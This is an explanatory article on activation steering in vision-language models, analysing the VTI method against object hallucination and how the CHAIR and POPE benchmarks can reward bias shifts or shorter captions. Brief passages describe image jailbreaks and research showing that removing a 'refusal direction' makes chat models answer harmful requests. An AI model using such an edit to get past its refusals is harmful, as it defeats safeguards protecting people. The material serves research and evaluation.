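# Activation steering of vision-language models against hallucination and image jailbreaks

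## Vision-language models, object hallucination and steering vectors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a kitchen and ask what is on the counter. Activation steering changes how such a model behaves while it runs, without changing its trained weights. It alters the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and answer, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. Researchers have tried it on two faults of VLMs in particular. One is object hallucination, where the model mentions things that the image doesn't contain. The other is that a model that refuses a harmful request in text alone will sometimes comply when the request comes with an image.

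### From image to answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B dates from 2023, but researchers were still running hallucination experiments on it in 2026, and its design is simple enough to follow by hand. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder (CLIP), a small two-layer network (the projector) and a language model (Vicuna, the decoder). The encoder has 24 layers and the decoder 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

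Suppose the image shows a dining room and the question is "Is there a chair in the image?" The software resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 square patches, 24 across and 24 down, each 14 pixels wide. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same number of tokens for one 336-pixel view in a related design. Each patch becomes a vector, and each encoder layer updates all the vectors, so that each patch can use information from every other patch. The projector then converts each vector to the length that the decoder uses for words. The resulting vectors are image tokens, which the decoder handles much as it handles text. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model with the same three-part design, enter the decoder's context like the embedding of any other token.

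The decoder now has one sequence, with the image tokens before the question. Each layer updates every token's vector using only that token and the ones before it. After the final layer, the decoder turns the last token's vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. It adds the highest-scoring entry (say, "Yes") to the sequence as a new token, then repeats the process until it produces a special token that ends the answer.

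The activation $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector that represents token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The image's 576 tokens have 18,432 activations across the decoder's 32 layers. An experimenter can change any of them, and the choice of layer and token determines what the change can affect.

The earliest place to steer is inside the image encoder. A change there happens before the model combines the image with the question, and it reaches the decoder only as altered image tokens. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents VTI, which adds vectors at every encoder layer and also in the decoder. Inside the decoder, an experimenter can edit the image tokens at some layer, and the question tokens then pick up the altered image from the next layer on. Editing the prompt tokens does not change the image tokens before them. Editing generated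 tokens affects only later text, one step at a time, so it has far more chances to change a long caption than a yes/no answer.

*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes experiments that steer image tokens, text tokens or both, but not answer tokens, because the experimenters wanted to change the model's understanding without intervening on its output. This distinction is weak, since a vector added to the prompt tokens can raise the score of "Yes" just as well as one added during answering.

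The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the encoder, projector and decoder, and its projector merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one image token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the activations of the first three decoder layers. A vector added to the image tokens at the first layer is therefore mixed with new image features straight afterwards. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the same technique, which the team dropped because they judged that the small benefit did not justify the extra computation.

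Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately and join them late. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples to align the projector and 665,000 to teach the combined model to follow instructions, a tiny amount compared with the language model's earlier training data. Most of what the decoder has learned therefore comes from text. This gives some reason to hope that techniques from text-only models will carry over, but also to suspect that the decoder will fall back on patterns learned from text when the image is unclear.

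### How a steering vector works

A steering vector is a direction in activation space along which an experimenter moves a model's activations at run time. It usually comes from contrast pairs, which are two inputs or two answers that differ mainly in one property. For hallucination, a pair might be the same photograph with two captions, one accurate and one mentioning a vase that isn't there. The experimenter runs the model on both sides of every pair, records the activations at some layer, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. The activations are often taken at the last token, because only that token can draw on the whole input.

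The simplest way to find it is to take the difference in means:

$$v = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-})$$

where $h^{+}$ are activations from the side to steer towards and $h^{-}$ those from the side to steer away from. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Say the positive activations are (3,1) and (5,1) and the negative ones are (1,0) and (1,2). The means are (4,1) and (1,1), so $v$ = (3,0). The negative examples also differ from each other in the second coordinate, but that variation averages out and leaves no trace in the direction.

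A common alternative is to subtract within each pair first and then take the first principal component of the differences, which is the single direction that captures as much of them as possible. VTI does this with 50 examples to remove whatever is peculiar to one image or caption. In the toy case the two differences are (2,1) and (4,−1), and their main direction is about (0.99, −0.11), nearly the same as before. Textbook principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which would change the answer to (0.71, −0.71) because it removes the shift that the pairs have in common. A principal component also has no built-in sign, so someone has to check which direction corresponds to "accurate".

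Once there is a direction, there are two basic things to do with it. The first is addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Take a new activation (2,4) and scale the direction to length one, which gives $\hat v$ = (1,0). Moving two units along it produces (4,4). The other operation removes the component of the activation that lies along the direction, by projection:

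$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

The dot product of (2,4) and (1,0) is 2, so the result is (0,4).

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so an activation already well on the positive side moves even further. Removal erases differences along the direction. For example, (2,4) and (7,4) both become (0,4), and later layers can't recover the original value from that activation. Removal is convenient because it has no strength to tune, but zero is not a neutral point. In the toy case, the negative examples average 1 along the direction, so removal moves the new activation past their average.

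Steering strengths from different experiments are hard to compare, because the effect of a given strength depends on the vector's norm and the size of the activations at that layer. Liu, Ye and colleagues searched for the best strength between 0.1 and 1.0. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports strengths from 25 to 75 in a colour demonstration with another model, but its intervention was not necessarily stronger.

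These steering methods were developed on text-only models over about a year. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two short prompts with opposite meanings and adds it to the activations while the model generates text. The same year, Zou and colleagues used the name representation engineering for a broader programme of finding and editing directions that represent concepts, which VTI cites as an inspiration. Rimsky and colleagues then introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages over many contrast pairs so that the vector depends less on the wording of any one pair. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied the difference in means to refusal, subtracting the mean activation on requests the model accepts from the mean on requests it refuses. They found that the resulting refusal direction largely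 controls whether the model refuses, in a range of open chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

### Object hallucination and its tests

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines object hallucination as describing objects that are inconsistent with the image or absent from it. The definition excludes wrong colours, counts and positions. In four VLMs of that time, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs that much of the models' training data was based on. The models also hallucinated objects that often appear alongside those in the image, such as a chair when the image shows a dining table.

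The older test is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed for the captioning systems of the day. Its two versions are both simple fractions:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose one caption names a person, a dog and a bench, and another names a car and a bus. Only the bench is absent from the captioned image. One of the five named objects is absent, so CHAIR-I is 20%. One of the two captions names an absent object, so CHAIR-S is 50%. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

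CHAIR recognises only the 80 COCO object categories, so it misses invented objects outside them, such as a lamp. It uses a synonym list so that "player" counts as a person, and it avoids counting a "hot dog" as a dog. It treats an object as present if either the COCO outlines or the captions that people wrote for the image include it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because COCO outlines dining tables but not coffee tables, while human captions leave out much of what is in view.

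CHAIR scores also vary with the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", its CHAIR-I was 10.5%. When they asked for "a brief description", the captions grew from 64 to 91 words and CHAIR-I rose to 18.8%. This was one of their reasons for proposing POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the objects asked about are in the image. POPE has three splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from objects that are common across the whole dataset ("popular"), or from objects that tend to appear alongside what is in the image ("adversarial"). Each split has 500 images with six questions per image, for 3,000 questions. The full benchmark repeats this on three image collections, for a total of 27,000 questions (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic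 Hallucination Detection*, 2025).

The usual POPE score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"):

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that says "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of 66.7%, so a model can score about 67 without using the image. The original LLaVA said "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0. Liu, Li and colleagues attributed its tendency to say "yes" to a lack of short yes/no answers in its training data. After they added such data, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 84.2 and 87.3, depending on the split.

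This also weakens an argument for POPE. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on the original LLaVA and found that F1 hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 3.2 for CHAIR-I. But all four F1 scores were between 66.7 and 68.7, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". Their check against captions is better evidence for POPE. Of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP said were absent when asked, none appeared in its captions.

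MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues (2023), tests more than whether models identify which objects are present. It has eight types of question, including attributes, counting, comparisons and spatial relations, and GPT-4 judges each free-form answer for hallucination and informativeness. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA trained on human feedback, beat its baselines on this benchmark by 60%. A test with a language model as judge can catch errors that CHAIR and POPE cannot, but its results depend on the judge.

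### Scoring well without seeing better

Steering pushes a model in the same direction on every input, which is a problem because both main tests reward some pushes unrelated to the image.

A steering vector can raise a model's POPE scores without giving it any new information about the images. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 about present objects and 50 about absent ones. It says "yes" to 45 of the present objects and 25 of the absent ones, for an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 75%. A vector that makes "no" slightly more likely everywhere flips the doubtful cases, more of which concern absent objects, so the model now says "yes" to 40 and 10. Accuracy and F1 both rise to 80%, and the shift towards "no" is visible only in the share of "yes" answers, which falls from 70% to 50%. If the vector is strong enough to make the model always say "no", hallucination looks cured when judged only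 by the rate of false confirmations, but accuracy is 50% and recall is zero.

The push can also go the other way. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39% of the time on the random COCO split, where 50% would be correct. They then tried two crude tricks, adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible and forcing a "yes" whenever the two answers were close. Both improved the scores about as much as contrastive decoding, an established family of methods against hallucination. On the adversarial split of another image collection, GQA, the same model answered "yes" 54% of the time, so a push towards "no" would restore the balance there.

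In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) report that their compressed copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly confirmed 43 absent objects on the random split and wrongly denied 309 present ones. Only about one error in eight was a hallucination, so a method could raise F1 considerably on that split without preventing any. On the adversarial split, the model wrongly confirmed 182 absent objects and wrongly denied 326 present ones, so denials were still the more common error.

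The same audit found a scoring problem that may matter just as much. One way to run POPE is to compare the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, "yes" and "no", instead of reading its written answer. But a vocabulary holds several versions of each word, with and without a capital or a leading space, and Jayakumar and Thilak found evaluation code that used a pair the model never produces. Scoring the same run with that pair lowered adversarial F1 from 82.2 to 76.1. Of six papers they surveyed, five claimed adversarial gains smaller than that gap, and none stated how it had extracted the answers. They could not establish that any of the six had made the mistake. Still, published adversarial baselines for this one frozen model range from 73.5 to 82.1 in their survey, so comparing a steered score from one paper with an unsteered score from another means very little.

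A model can lower its CHAIR scores by naming fewer objects. If the two captions above had named only the person and the car, CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S would both have been zero, but the captions would have omitted half of the objects present. The standard safeguard is to also report object recall, the share of present objects that the captions name, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does.

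*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that their developers had trained on preference data to hallucinate less. All four had a lower CHAIR-I than the base model, in the best case 3.4% against 14.4%, but also lower recall, between 65% and 76% against 80.5%. Lee then made the base model stop earlier, without further training, by adding a constant to the score of the end-of-answer token until the model's recall matched that of each trained version. For three of the four, stopping early reproduced 58 to 86% of the improvement in CHAIR-I. None of the four had a significantly higher F1 score on distinct objects than the base model.

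Caption length is a poor proxy for recall here. The trained models named fewer different things than the base model, although they wrote 75 to 93 words per caption against its 90. Matching the base model to them by word count explained at most 24% of the gain. In other cases, captions clearly get shorter. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports an intervention that cut hallucination while captions fell from 61 to 30 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. When both versions were limited to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S still dropped from 28.0% to 21.5%, so part of the improvement is probably real, although the altered model still wrote shorter captions.

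To support a claim that steering reduces object hallucination, a paper therefore needs to report the share of "yes" answers alongside a better POPE score, and recall alongside a better CHAIR score.

### Image jailbreaks and refusal

Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests. An image jailbreak is an input whose image helps make the model comply with such a request. The harmful content may be in the text, in the image, or only in the combination of the two.

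Researchers measure the weakness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Some evaluations count an answer as any reply without stock refusal phrases, while others use a second model to judge whether the reply is harmful. The two methods can give very different rates for a steered model, because too strong a vector can reduce the output to gibberish. A phrase search counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while a judge looking for harmful content counts it as a failed one.

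Over-refusal, the opposite fault, is the refusal of harmless requests, and it has the same role here as recall does for captions. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Suppose steering reduces the number of harmful requests answered from 30 in 200 to 2, but raises refusals of harmless requests from 4 in 200 to 60. Some operators might accept that trade, but most would not, and they cannot judge it if a paper reports only the first pair of numbers. A picture of a kitchen knife with a question about how to sharpen it is a much better test of over-refusal than holiday photographs, because crude steering towards refusal is likely to block that sort of request first.

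## Visual and textual intervention vectors against hallucination

Visual and textual intervention (VTI) adds one set of steering vectors to a VLM's image encoder and another to its decoder, to make the model name fewer objects that are not in the image. Liu and colleagues published it as a preprint in October 2024. The conference version, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2025), reports the same main results and adds some ablations (experiments that vary one part of a method at a time). The method came from a theory about where hallucinations originate, but the evidence for that theory is considerably weaker than the evidence that VTI reduces hallucination.

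### Unstable image features

An ideal image encoder would give nearly the same output for a clean photograph and a slightly grainy copy, because both show the same scene. Liu and colleagues tested this by making 50 perturbed copies of an image, for example by adding random noise or hiding some patches, and measuring how much each encoder feature varied across the copies. Most features hardly changed, but about 15% varied strongly. They theorize that the decoder makes mistakes because it is too sensitive to these unstable features. They expect this problem especially in VLMs, because the encoder and decoder have had little training together.

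They then ran two experiments with captions. In one, the model described perturbed images, and hallucination tended to go up. According to the conference version, the perturbations were mild, with noise variances of 0.001 or 0.01 and mask ratios of 0.1 or 0.3. CHAIR-S stayed between 50% and 57%, so the harm was small. In the other experiment, they averaged the features over many perturbed copies. CHAIR-S fell, and fell further as they added copies, for every kind of noise they used.

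The averaging result is the more interesting of the two because noise alone didn't help. But averaging changes all the features, so the result doesn't show that the unstable 15% were responsible. Averaging also discards detail. When Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the averaged features, it classified only about 62% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A decoder that receives blurrier features may just mention fewer objects, and neither version of the paper reports recall for this experiment.

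Averaging is also slow, since 50 copies need 50 passes through the encoder for every new image. VTI is an attempt to get the same benefit from a fixed vector.

### The visual vector

For an example image $v$, the procedure starts with 50 random masks, each of which hides some of the patches. The encoder processes the 50 masked copies and the original. At each layer $\ell$ and patch position $t$, the experimenter averages the masked activations and subtracts the original one:

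$$\Delta_{\ell,t} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_{\ell,t}(C_i(v)) - h_{\ell,t}(v)$$

Here $C_i(v)$ is the copy under the $i$-th mask and $m$ is 50. With only two masks, if the original activation is (5,2) and the masked copies give (3,1) and (3,3), the mean is (3,2), and subtracting the original gives (−2,0).

Liu and colleagues repeat the calculation for 50 images (one passage of the conference version gives 80) and take the first principal component of the differences, separately for each layer and position. At run time they add this component, $d$, multiplied by the strength $\alpha$, to the activations of every new image. They do this at every layer and position because the encoder has no counterpart to the decoder's last token. LLaVA-1.5 therefore has 13,824 vectors (24 layers × 576 positions), and the vectors added at the top left corner of an image differ from those added at the centre.

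### The textual vector

The decoder's vectors come from pairs of captions for each example image, one without hallucinations and one that mentions things that aren't there. To produce the hallucinated captions, Liu and colleagues followed a method from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which had found that hallucinated objects mostly appear where the model gives its chosen word a low probability. GPT-3.5 listed objects that often occur alongside those in the image. LLaVA-1.5 then wrote a caption that included one word from this list and one from a list of objects it was uncertain about.

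The model processes the image followed by each caption, and the experimenter records the activation of the last token at every decoder layer:

$$\Delta_{\ell} = h_{\ell}(\text{image, accurate caption}) - h_{\ell}(\text{image, hallucinated caption})$$

The first principal component over the examples gives one vector per layer, which is added to the decoder's activations with its own strength, $\beta$. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) describes methods of this type as adding the same direction to every token in the sequence. Those tokens include the image tokens, so the "textual" vector also changes how the decoder represents the image.

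The name "textual vector" is also misleading, because both inputs in each pair include the image. A caption that mentions a water bottle is true or false only relative to an image. The last token's activation can reflect whether the caption matches because the image is present; otherwise, the difference within a pair could reflect only the wording. VTI's success therefore doesn't show that a vector from text alone would work. Liu and colleagues could have measured how much the image contributes by running the same captions with no image or the wrong one, but neither version includes this test.

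The caption pairs also differ in more than accuracy. In the paper's one printed example, which shows a young man sitting on a pile of luggage on a train or bus, the accurate caption has about 130 words and the hallucinated one about 80. The hallucinated caption adds a water bottle, but it also leaves out the benches and ends by saying that the reason for a man's smile is uncertain. If the other pairs are similar, the vector mixes accuracy with length and style. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* indeed reports that VTI affects how the end-of-answer token competes with other tokens.

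### Results on captions

Liu and colleagues tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, three VLMs from 2023. To test captioning, they asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP to describe 500 COCO images in detail.

| Model | Steering | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | visual only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
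| LLaVA-1.5 | textual only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP | none | 54.0 | 18.1 | 71.1 | 115.3 |
| InstructBLIP | visual only | 49.1 | 12.1 | 72.5 | 104.2 |
| InstructBLIP | textual only | 48.7 | 14.2 | 72.1 | 98.7 |
| InstructBLIP | both | 43.4 | 11.8 | 70.1 | 105.8 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image (CHAIR-S) fell by almost a third. The captions became 8% shorter but named slightly more of the objects that were present, so the model did not improve merely by saying less. This is better than Lee's result for the four preference-trained versions of LLaVA, all of which lost recall. InstructBLIP's recall fell by one point with both vectors, a small loss compared with its drop of more than ten points in CHAIR-S.

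The two sets of vectors also seem to have different effects. One set alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S by 7.8 points and the other by 10.0, while both together lowered it by 15.2. On InstructBLIP, the combined reduction was slightly larger than the sum of the two separate reductions. If both sets mostly corrected the same captions, adding the second would have helped much less.

These results depend on the steering strengths, which differ between benchmarks. The vectors stay the same, and Liu and colleagues describe them as independent of task and dataset. For captions with both sets of vectors on, the preprint gives strengths of 0.2 for the visual vectors and 0.4 for the textual ones, while the conference version gives 0.4 for both but reports identical results. For the other benchmarks, the preprint uses 0.9 for both. Neither version mentions a separate set of images for choosing the strengths,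 so the choice may favour VTI a little. Liu and colleagues also didn't test any single setting on all the benchmarks, although a deployed model would have to use one setting for both captions and questions, or switch between settings.

The reason for the low caption strengths is revealing. Liu and colleagues chose them to keep the captions at a similar length, which suggests that stronger steering makes captions shorter. Liu and colleagues also tried strengths of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 in all combinations, and hallucination fell steadily:

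| Both strengths | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 |
| 0.3 | 41.8 |
| 0.5 | 35.2 |
| 0.8 | 21.8 |

A CHAIR-S of 21.8% would be a remarkable result, but they give neither recall nor length for these runs. It could mean that the model describes images much more accurately or that it writes two cautious sentences and stops. (The unsteered score is also six points higher here than in the main results, and they don't explain the difference.)

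### Results on yes/no questions

On POPE, accuracy averaged over the three splits rose from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. Neither version of the paper reports the share of "yes" answers, but precision and recall are enough to work it out, because half of the objects in POPE are present:

$$\text{share of "yes"} = \frac{\text{recall}}{2 \times \text{precision}} \qquad \text{absent objects confirmed} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

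These are the results for the adversarial split:

| Model | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.8% → 80.0% | 24% → 15% | 50% → 47% |
| InstructBLIP | 83.1% → 85.7% | 38% → 30% | 60% → 58% |
| Qwen-VL | 70.6% → 77.7% | 7% → 10% | 39% → 44% |

The results for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP support VTI. Both models confirmed more of the present objects and fewer of the absent ones, while the balance between "yes" and "no" answers hardly changed. A general shift towards one answer could not produce both improvements.

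Qwen-VL, by contrast, confirmed more absent objects with VTI than without it on all three splits (from 3% to 5% on the random split and from 3% to 7% on the popular one). Its accuracy rose only because it denied fewer objects that were present. This helps a model that answers "no" too often, but by the definition of object hallucination, VTI made Qwen-VL hallucinate more on this test. There are no caption results for Qwen-VL to show whether VTI has the same effect on its captions.

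The baseline for LLaVA-1.5 is also low. VTI raised the model's average F1 from 79.4 to 85.9, but its developers had already reported about the same score for the unsteered 7B version. On the adversarial split, VTI reached 82.1, which is below the lowest score the developers reported and no higher than the best unsteered score in Jayakumar and Thilak's survey. Different prompts, decoding settings or ways of extracting the answer could explain the low baseline. VTI still improved on the paper's own baseline, but part of the gain may come from compensating for a set-up that suited the model badly.

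### Other kinds of question

MMHal-Bench tests more than whether a model correctly identifies which objects are in an image. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average rating from 1.99 to 2.90 and reduced its hallucination rate from 61.5% to 51.0%. VTI did better overall on this benchmark than VCD and OPERA, two methods that change how the model chooses its words.

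Ratings improved in all eight categories. The largest gains were on questions about things not in the image (1.08 to 2.42), descriptions of the whole image (1.17 to 2.42) and object attributes such as colour (2.58 to 3.75). Counting improved from 1.67 to 2.42, spatial relations from 2.00 to 2.83, comparisons from 2.58 to 3.50 and questions about the environment from 3.00 to 3.50. Liu and colleagues found that the visual vectors helped more with attributes and comparisons, and the textual vectors with counting and questions about absent things.

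The results for individual categories are weak evidence. The benchmark has 96 questions, 12 per category, so a single answer that goes from 0 to 6 raises a category's average by half a point. The drop in the overall hallucination rate is a difference of ten questions, from 59 to 49.

The conference version uses the same benchmark to compare ways of combining the examples. Using one principal component or three gave the same hallucination rate, 51.0%. A simple average gave 58.0%, only a third of the improvement. The average and the first principal component point in nearly the same direction when the differences between the pairs agree, so either the 50 examples don't agree very well or the two vectors had different lengths and needed different strengths. This matters for anyone building a simpler version of VTI with a plain difference in means.

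Liu and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a layer draws on each of the other tokens when it updates one. Applying the textual vectors shifted the answer tokens' average attention away from other text and toward the image tokens. They take this as a sign that the model relies more on the image and less on continuing its own text plausibly. That interpretation is reasonable, but a model can attend more to an image and still misread it. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes hallucinations in which the model names the wrong thing because it attends strongly to an ambiguous region. Extra attention would not help with those hallucinations and could make them worse.

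### The direction of the visual vector

The theory is about mild perturbations, and Liu and colleagues write that they mask "a few patches" of each image. However, the appendix in both versions of the paper gives a mask ratio of 0.99 for the visual vector, and neither version defines "mask ratio".

Each mask appears to hide 99% of the image. If the masks work on the encoder's patches, about 6 of the 576 remain visible in each copy. The chance that a given patch is hidden in all 50 copies is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. For most positions, the average would therefore come entirely from copies in which that part of the image was blank.

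If the paper uses the term consistently, a ratio of 0.99 means that almost everything is hidden. The caption experiment used ratios of 0.1 and 0.3 for mild perturbations. If the ratio were the share of patches left visible, those masks would have hidden 90% and 70% of the image, too much for a mild perturbation. That reading would fit the description in the text, though, because each mask at 0.99 would hide only about six patches.

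This changes what the vector does. An encoder that sees almost nothing gives roughly the same activation, $b_{\ell,t}$, whatever the original photograph showed. The difference is then

$$\Delta_{\ell,t} \approx b_{\ell,t} - h_{\ell,t}(v)$$

This vector points from the activation for a real photograph to the activation for a blank image. Adding the part of this difference that is common across photographs to a new image's activation moves it partway towards "blank". Contrastive decoding uses degraded images in the opposite way, by moving the model's output away from the answer it would give to a degraded image.

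The results also don't neatly fit the possibility that a push towards blankness reduces hallucination, perhaps by making objects for which the encoder has only weak evidence disappear first. Such a push should also make some present objects disappear, which would lower recall, but LLaVA-1.5's recall rose by more than three points with the visual vectors alone.

Liu and colleagues do have a direct test of whether the visual vectors stabilise the features. They applied five kinds of corruption to images (masking, blur, noise, elastic distortion and changes in brightness), with 100 perturbed copies for each kind, and the features varied less with the vectors than without them. The trouble is that adding a constant to a set of numbers doesn't change their variance:

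$$\text{Var}(h + \alpha d) = \text{Var}(h)$$

Adding the same vector to all 100 copies leaves the distances between them unchanged at that layer, so any reduction must come from later layers. The layers of CLIP's encoder rescale activations before using them, so a large constant component makes all other differences relatively smaller. Many large vectors could have this effect, including ones unrelated to averaging or masks. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would show whether the effect is specific to this vector, but neither version of the paper includes one.

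The classifier test has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues report that the visual vectors reduced variance with little loss of ImageNet accuracy, whereas plain averaging lowered accuracy to about 62%. This shows that steering keeps more information than averaging does. However, a linear classifier trained on shifted features can cancel out a constant shift by adjusting its thresholds. The decoder's weights are fixed, so it can't compensate in this way.

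Good benchmark scores don't rule out a loss of visual information. Zhou (2026) removed a substantial fraction of the image tokens from several open VLMs and found that scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark barely fell. A vector that erased part of the image could therefore also have little effect on such scores.

### Causes outside the encoder

Other work supports a weaker version of the theory, in which faulty image features cause some hallucinations. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5's POPE score drops sharply after a few steps of an adversarial attack, which searches for the small image changes that do the most damage. This shows that the encoder is fragile, although ordinary photographs don't contain changes optimised to mislead it. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) tests conditions closer to normal use, and finds that removing about 1.5% of the image tokens, or around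 nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576, removes much of the hallucination. If so few tokens cause the problem, it is odd that VTI works by shifting all of them.

But some hallucinations persist when their apparent visual source is removed. *Same Attention, Different Truths* proposes identifying these by hiding the image regions the model attended to most when it named the absent object, then generating the answer again. If the object disappears from the answer, the image features probably caused the hallucination. If the model still names it, the object probably came from the context, as when a dining table leads the model to mention a chair. Stabilizing image features would do little to prevent hallucinations that come from context.

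Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, found that models gradually favour words supported by the image less as an answer gets longer. Encoder instability alone does not easily explain this, because a model like LLaVA-1.5 encodes the image once, before the first word, so any unstable features stay the same throughout the caption. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, likewise look beyond the encoder and attribute part of the problem to visual features mixing with text representations in the deeper layers.

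VTI's own results also suggest that unstable image features are at most one cause of hallucination among several. Used alone, the textual vectors reduced CHAIR-S slightly more than the visual vectors did on both models, even though they leave the encoder unchanged. Liu and colleagues accept that some hallucinations start in the decoder, which is why they added the textual vectors. It remains unclear whether the visual vectors work by correcting unstable image features.

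### Newer models

Neither version of the paper tests a VLM released after 2023, and the method may not carry over unchanged to newer models. Each visual vector is tied to a fixed patch position, which makes sense for LLaVA-1.5 because it uses a single image size. Many newer VLMs divide larger images into more patches, so the 300th patch can be near the centre of one image and near the top of another. Adapting the method to these models would require replacing the 13,824 vectors with one per layer, or finding a way to stretch them to each image's shape.

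Qwen3-VL also feeds intermediate encoder features into the decoder, so a shift at every encoder layer would reach the decoder several times, and steering strengths that suited LLaVA-1.5 could easily be too high. The textual vectors need only caption pairs and access to the decoder's activations, so they should be much easier to recompute for a new model.

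## What else a hallucination direction changes

VTI's textual vectors may mix accuracy, length and style. This would be an example of entanglement, where one direction in activation space carries several properties, so moving an activation along it changes them all. Suppose an activation's first coordinate tracks how closely the text follows the image, and its second tracks how close the model is to ending its answer. Adding (2,1) makes the text more faithful but also makes the model stop sooner, and doubling the strength doubles both effects.

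Using more examples doesn't solve this, because averaging keeps every difference that the pairs have in common, including those the experimenter didn't want.

### Stopping sooner

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* reports CHAIR-S and caption length for VTI at increasing steering strengths. As the strength increased, hallucination fell and captions got steadily shorter.

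To find out why, they gave the model the same fixed text with and without VTI. At each position $t$, they compared the score $z_t$ of the end-of-answer token with that of its best competitor:

$$\text{margin}_t = \max_{y \neq \text{end}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{end})$$

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token stops when the margin between the best other token and the end token falls below zero. VTI lowered this margin consistently across the caption. In the middle of a sentence, a drop from 9 to 7 changes nothing because another word is still far ahead, but at the end of a sentence, where the margin might be only 1, the same drop ends the caption.

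The researchers conclude that VTI reduces hallucination by making the model stop early, not by correcting what it writes. Their own results on 1,000 COCO images only partly support this. (The table also includes Nullu and MESA, which come up below.)

| Model | Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
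| LLaVA-1.5 | Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL | none | 38.7 | 14.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-VL | VTI | 31.4 | 9.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL | Nullu | 34.2 | 10.3 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
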